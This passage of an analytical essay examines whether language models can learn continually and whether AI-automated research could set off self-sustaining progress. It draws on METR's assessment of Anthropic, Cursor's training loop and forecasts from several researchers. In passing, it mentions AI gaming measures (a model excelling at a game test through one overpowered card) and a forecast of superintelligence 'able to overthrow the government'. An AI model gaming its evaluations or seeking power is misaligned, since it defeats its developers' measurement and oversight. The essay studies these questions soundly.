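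It also preserved plasticity better. The researchers took models already trained on one subject and trained them on HoVer-hard with ordinary reinforcement learning. After 400 steps, the model that had first learned physics by reinforcement learning alone reached 19.9%, while the one that had used both loops reached 24.2%. Of the models that had first learned maths, the one trained by reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there, while the one that had used both loops learned nearly as well as a model with no earlier training. A collapse this quick looks more like a training run breaking down than like the slow decline in the picture experiments, so the two may have different causes.

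In the most demanding test, a model was trained on HoVer, CodeIO and physics in turn, for 200 steps each. During the CodeIO stage, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 18.5% to a peak of 21.1%, while the combined method reached 39.8%.

These are some of the best results for a language model that keeps learning by updating its weights, but they cover only three tasks, far fewer than 2,000. The tasks also had automatic checks, which the invoice assistant would mostly lack.

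*Nested Learning*, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google presented in late 2025, makes different parts of a network learn at different speeds. Their design, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks. One block might update every few dozen tokens and another only after thousands, so that recent details and lasting knowledge are stored separately. Sutton's step sizes apply the same principle to individual weights, but the network learns those speeds instead of having a designer choose them. Hope did better than ordinary transformers of similar size in Google's tests, but the largest version had only about 1.3 billion weights.

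### Learning from customers

Some companies already update models from use. Cursor is the best-documented case, because its autocomplete model gets a clear signal every time a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. In September 2025 the company described how it trained the model on this signal with reinforcement learning. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

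$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Because the method needs answers from the current version of the model, Cursor had to release new versions many times a day. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28% more often.

Charlie O'Neill described a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, in the September 2026 discussion with Patel. According to 张, Cursor tests an updated version against its internal benchmark every five hours, releases it if it has improved and discards it otherwise.

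Cursor's models are an exception to the rule that training on rewards ends before release. But the loop works partly because Cursor can pool data from a huge number of people doing similar things. Baseten (2026), the company where O'Neill leads model training, contrasts this with an employee, who may hear an instruction once and have to follow it from then on. The office worker who corrects a date format likewise provides only one example. Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on one example damages what it has already learned, which is why companies use large batches.

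O'Neill has seen companies try to update a model gradually for a single customer. He said that after hundreds of small updates, both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation lead to catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses general abilities it had learned earlier. Reinforcement learning preserves these abilities better because it changes the weights very little, he said, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. His account agrees with *RL's Razor* about reinforcement learning, but he reports more forgetting from distillation than the published experiments showed, perhaps because those experiments were much shorter.

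Beren Millidge said companies still train new base models because improvement eventually levels off if they keep training the same one. Starting again with random weights restores plasticity, and training on the old and new data together prevents forgetting. This is extremely expensive, so companies don't do it each time a customer corrects the model.

According to Baseten, Millidge has also argued that the conflict between learning and remembering is more fundamental, because a memory points to representations spread across the network rather than containing the information itself. An assistant's memory of an angry client, for example, might depend on its general representation of anger. If further learning changes that representation, the memory points to something different, even though the memory itself hasn't changed. Protecting old memories would require either keeping the general representations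 fairly stable or updating the memories along with them.

Frequent updates also make a model harder to test. In a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. Cursor can run a coding benchmark every five hours, but a thorough safety evaluation takes longer.

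### Repair or replacement?

The speakers in Patel's discussion expected the interval between new models to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that learning through the weights may be closer than people assume, because the ingredients already exist and developers mainly need to make them work together at scale.

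Sutton and Javed disagree less than their slogans suggest. Javed thinks their algorithms could produce a language model that learns new things without catastrophic forgetting, provided a developer trains it with them from the start. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to replace the learning algorithm, which is a smaller change than giving up language models. In the discussion Patel published, O'Neill wondered more broadly how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

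No published experiment comes close to showing that existing language models can become continual learners. To show this, their defenders would need to update one from ordinary use for many months, through thousands of small changes, without reverting to an earlier version. The model would have to keep its old abilities and learn its thousandth task about as easily as a fresh copy would. It should also beat the same model with frozen weights and a good set of notes, since otherwise updating the weights would add risk for no benefit.

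To show that their approach works, Sutton and Javed would need to train a network with their algorithms at a scale where it can use language well, then have it learn from a single stream of experience without losing what it knew. Showing that the approach is *necessary* would also require evidence that repairs to ordinary language models keep failing as the models grow and the methods improve. O'Neill's report of forgetting after a few hundred updates is a start, but it describes the methods of 2026, several of which were less than a year old.

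## Does the lack of continual learning stop further progress?

No published method lets a language model keep learning on the job for months. Patel no longer expects this gap to delay progress for long, because an AI may invent such a method.

### Why Patel changed his mind

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described companies as training skills into their models one at a time, such as browsing the web or building financial models in Excel. He couldn't see why anyone who expected a human-like learner soon would be enthusiastic about this, since such a learner would make the approach pointless. Early in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

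By November, Patel thought that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only a couple of years off, and possibly a couple of months. His argument has four steps:

1. AI research is full of goals that a computer can score, such as lowering a model's prediction error or reaching the same error with less computation.
2. Models improve very quickly at tasks like this, as mathematics has shown, even though they don't learn on the job.
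3. They will therefore soon match the best people at AI research.
4. Automated researchers will then pack years of progress into one, and the resulting systems will be generally capable in the way that people are.

If he is right, training skills into models, which he dismissed in 2025, does matter, because AI research is one of the skills that companies can train.

Patel thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians prove theorems partly to understand something, so working through a long list of obscure conjectures may teach them little. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes its model better, and it will use a trick nobody can explain. The researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that the transformer, which appeared in 2017, could have been invented two years earlier. Patel takes this as a sign that AI research rewards persistence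 and wide knowledge of other people's ideas, which models have in abundance.

He also cites figures from the companies. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who use AI most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures show how much researchers rely on AI, but a researcher's spending can rise sevenfold without a sevenfold increase in the rate of discovery.

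### Can a computer score AI research?

Later that month, Patel answered his critics. One reader, who used AI every day at work and had seen nothing like what Patel described, asked whether he had a real job where he did the same. Patel mostly agreed with the criticism, saying that models are still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can help solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he said his argument only requires today's models to be good at AI research, which could then produce as much progress in one year as came between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

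Cindy Wu raised a more damaging objection on X. She thinks most of the work of building general intelligence is turning a vague aim into a number that a model can't raise by cheating, which someone has to do before the model can improve its score. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

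Patel replied that good measures already exist. A developer can check a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open maths problems it solves. He added that good methods tend to spread beyond the task they were developed for. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also works well for predicting text and generating images.

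Loss is a less complete measure than he suggests, since GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different abilities. It also doesn't measure continual learning, because a model could have an excellent loss and still forget a correction by the next day. The video game test comes much closer to measuring it, but also illustrates Wu's worry, since GPT-6 Astra suddenly excelled at Earthborne Rangers by using one overpowered card.

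Wu also doubted that AI could supply the data that better models need. Patel answered that machine learning researchers can improve data, for instance by filtering it better, without being experts in anything else, so automated researchers could too. This answer is strongest for pretraining on public text, which is what Patel studied. It is much less helpful for data such as a touchy client's reactions, which can't be obtained by filtering web text.

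His argument also assumes that a model can do research without learning the way a human researcher does. That assumption is more plausible for AI research than for most office work, because AI researchers keep their code, results and failed attempts in a form that a new agent can read. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes largely by sending one another text.

Continual learning may be one of the slower problems for automated researchers to work on. To test whether a network still learns well on its 2,000th task, a researcher must first train it on the previous 1,999, and extra chips won't let the network do them all at once. Automated researchers could test many networks in parallel and use shorter tests to discard the bad ones. But a method that works for fifty tasks may fail by the thousandth, as O'Neill found when companies updated models hundreds of times.

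### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, which had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

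METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends a good deal on how one makes the comparison:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
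| The same, with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are misleading.

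Counting unreleased models also affects the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump in the spring of 2026, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

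Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw all of it might still be unsure.

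Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. In an August report, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just under two in the private version of that report. It considered the estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

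### What the index measures

The index is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original combines many benchmarks by giving each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and choosing the values that best fit the known scores through the formula

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where *a* is how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 0.1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, one that is 10 points better scores 73%, and one that is 40 points better scores 98%. Beyond that, the benchmark can hardly distinguish one model from another, and the index has to rely on harder ones. This lets Epoch compare models from different years that never took the same tests.

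Ordinary benchmarks start each task afresh, so a model loses no points for forgetting earlier ones. The index could therefore rise twice as fast without any progress on continual learning. METR's result strongly supports Patel's claim that research can speed up while the gap remains, but it isn't evidence that the gap is closing.

The index can also miss progress in research ability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes an internal Anthropic model that scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, about a month's progress, but did far better on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic built it for research without giving it many general skills.

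### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

First, better models come from both better methods and more training computation. Suppose each used to provide half of the progress, and the total rate of progress now has to double from 1 to 2. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, it still provides 0.5, so better methods have to provide 1.5 and must arrive three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

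Second, finding better methods takes experiments as well as people, and experiments need chips. She assumes that both matter equally, so that

$$\text{research output} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment computation}}$$

With the same chips, tripling the output takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.

Third, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now multiplies labour at Anthropic by about ten, as if every researcher had ten days to work for each calendar day.

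Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, which seems to confirm her guess, but people are bad at judging this. METR (2026) said in a May review that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and coarsely worded, and partly because METR had previously found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Another problem, raised in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that people use AI for low-value jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher who has an agent draw twenty extra graphs has done more work but may not have learned anything sooner.

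Cotra's estimate depends on its assumptions. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right, better methods need to arrive only 1.8 times as fast, and labour needs to increase about 3.2-fold, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

### Could a language model invent its own replacement?

Charlie O'Neill doubts that today's models can find what comes after them. In the September discussion, Patel asked what technical problem would be the most likely reason if superintelligence didn't exist by 2036. O'Neill compared AI with Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip appeared to grow smoothly for decades, but he said this growth depended on a long series of separate inventions. If AI needs another such invention and current AI can't produce it, progress could stall.

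O'Neill separates research with a goal that someone can specify in advance from research where the researchers have to find the goal. His example of the second kind is GPT. DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games when Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, chose to train a model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, without a benchmark to direct him to that task.

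The transformer and GPT support opposite conclusions because the transformer was a better way to reach a goal that translation researchers already had, while GPT came from choosing a new goal. Continual learning looks more like the transformer, since Sutton, Patel and many others have already said what they want, and researchers have begun to build tests for it. But those tests are short and imperfect, and if the solution requires abandoning next-token prediction, as Sutton thinks, somebody may also have to choose a different goal.

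Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to pursue. Beren Millidge said that a self-improving system has to repeatedly set a goal, pursue it and judge the result, for a long time and without going off track. He warned that this might prove unusually hard for AI, although people find it natural.

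John Schulman worried about whatever models are worst at, because that part of the work delays the rest. Suppose models do 90% of a research project a hundred times faster, and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. The project then takes 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109 of the original time, which makes it about nine times faster. Even with infinitely fast models, it would be at most ten times faster.

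Still, none of the three thinks a stall is likely enough to plan around. 张 reports finding it credible that AI would make researchers ten times as productive within two years. Schulman thought AI might surpass top experts at all the thinking people do on computers in three or four years. Millidge described a disappointing 2036 in which continual learning remained unsolved and AI failed to generalise from practice to the real world, but he called this scenario unlikely.

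Lambert doesn't expect faster engineering to change the nature of the models, but he thinks good ideas will become more valuable than good execution once agents handle the engineering.

### Would the loop sustain itself?

In September 2026, before METR's assessment, the futurist and science fiction writer Naam (2026) accepted in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI helps to improve AI, but estimated that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expected extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

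A simplified version of the loop shows why its strength matters so much. Suppose that one unit of improvement in AI helps researchers find another *r* units, which help them find *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \ldots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If *r* is 0.2, the feedback adds a quarter to the original improvement and then dies away, for a total of 1.25. The total grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more. Naam estimates the current strength of the feedback at about 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where feedback becomes self-sustaining at 1.

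METR's assessment makes Naam's argument that there were no signs of acceleration hard to defend. It doesn't refute the rest of his case, because one doubling in the pace of progress doesn't mean the pace will keep doubling. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so Naam can't check it.

Time could also limit the loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Suppose one generation of AI takes six months to build the next, which takes three months to build its successor, and so on, each taking half as long as the last. Then infinitely many generations fit inside a year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12 months. If training and testing always take at least a month,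 there can be at most twelve generations a year. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so slower loops could still change the world very quickly.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the loop for a different reason. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he said the main disagreement was about whether AI could improve itself enormously with a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the idea he questions, in which systems that automate AI research build better systems, which then build better ones. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

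Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated him, puts the chance above 50%. He expects models' inefficient use of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research, leaving systems that learn fast from all sorts of experience. Erdil's doubts imply that automated research might not produce such systems if doing so requires far more experiments or data than the available chips and records can supply.

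In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they expect how quickly people and organisations change to determine how fast AI affects the world.

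Patel could accept the chasm and still hold that AI research lies on the right side of it. Kapoor and his colleagues have a better answer to what follows from that view. Even if AI companies invent an assistant that learns, a firm using it still has to decide whose corrections it should learn from and who is responsible for its mistakes, and more research at AI companies won't settle those questions.

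### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, sharply shortened the group's forecasts. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down a lot. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave an even more dramatic near-term forecast.

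| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Christiano | 1 in 3 chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow the government, without a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | 35 to 65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Schulman | AI beats top experts at all thinking done on computers in 3 to 4 years |
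| Erdil | Even odds of full automation by 2040 |

These forecasts are about different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. "Full automation", for instance, includes physical work, which Schulman's forecast doesn't. The forecasts also aren't independent. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is speeding up one lab's research, and Patel opens his case with METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the hidden evidence turned out to be weaker than METR thinks, several of the forecast dates would move later together.

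### What the next year could settle

The disagreement rests on a few assumptions, and 2027 should test some of them much better than others.

The easiest question to test is whether the acceleration compounds. METR or another evaluator could repeat the measurement in late 2027. If Anthropic were still improving at about twice the old pace, that would suggest a large one-off gain and support Naam's view. Three or four times the old pace would support Kokotajlo's. The test requires benchmarks that the best models haven't already mastered, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

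Companies could also measure how much AI speeds up their researchers, for example by giving some teams a new model a few weeks before others and comparing how soon each team finishes similar projects. Redwood Research considers this disagreement unusually easy to settle with data, and says it would substantially shorten its forecasts if the speedup were much larger than it expects.

Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, so he will be wrong, but not badly, if human researchers are still essential that December. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the large online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Steam sells many thousands of games, most of them obscure, so a model that could beat any of them would have to learn a lot while playing. Even Erdil,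 whose forecast has the latest date in the table, therefore expects real progress on learning from experience, at least within a single game.

It should also become clearer whether the gap between checkable and open-ended work is closing. Epoch AI can keep asking new models to produce its own graphics and reports, and firms will notice whether they still have to correct the same mistake every week.

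O'Neill's worry is the hardest to test. People took years to get from one paradigm to the next, so a year in which AI failed to find one would prove very little. It would be much more informative if a group of agents, told only to make a network that keeps learning, came up with a method that still worked after thousands of tasks, because current AI would then have invented the continual learning it lacks.
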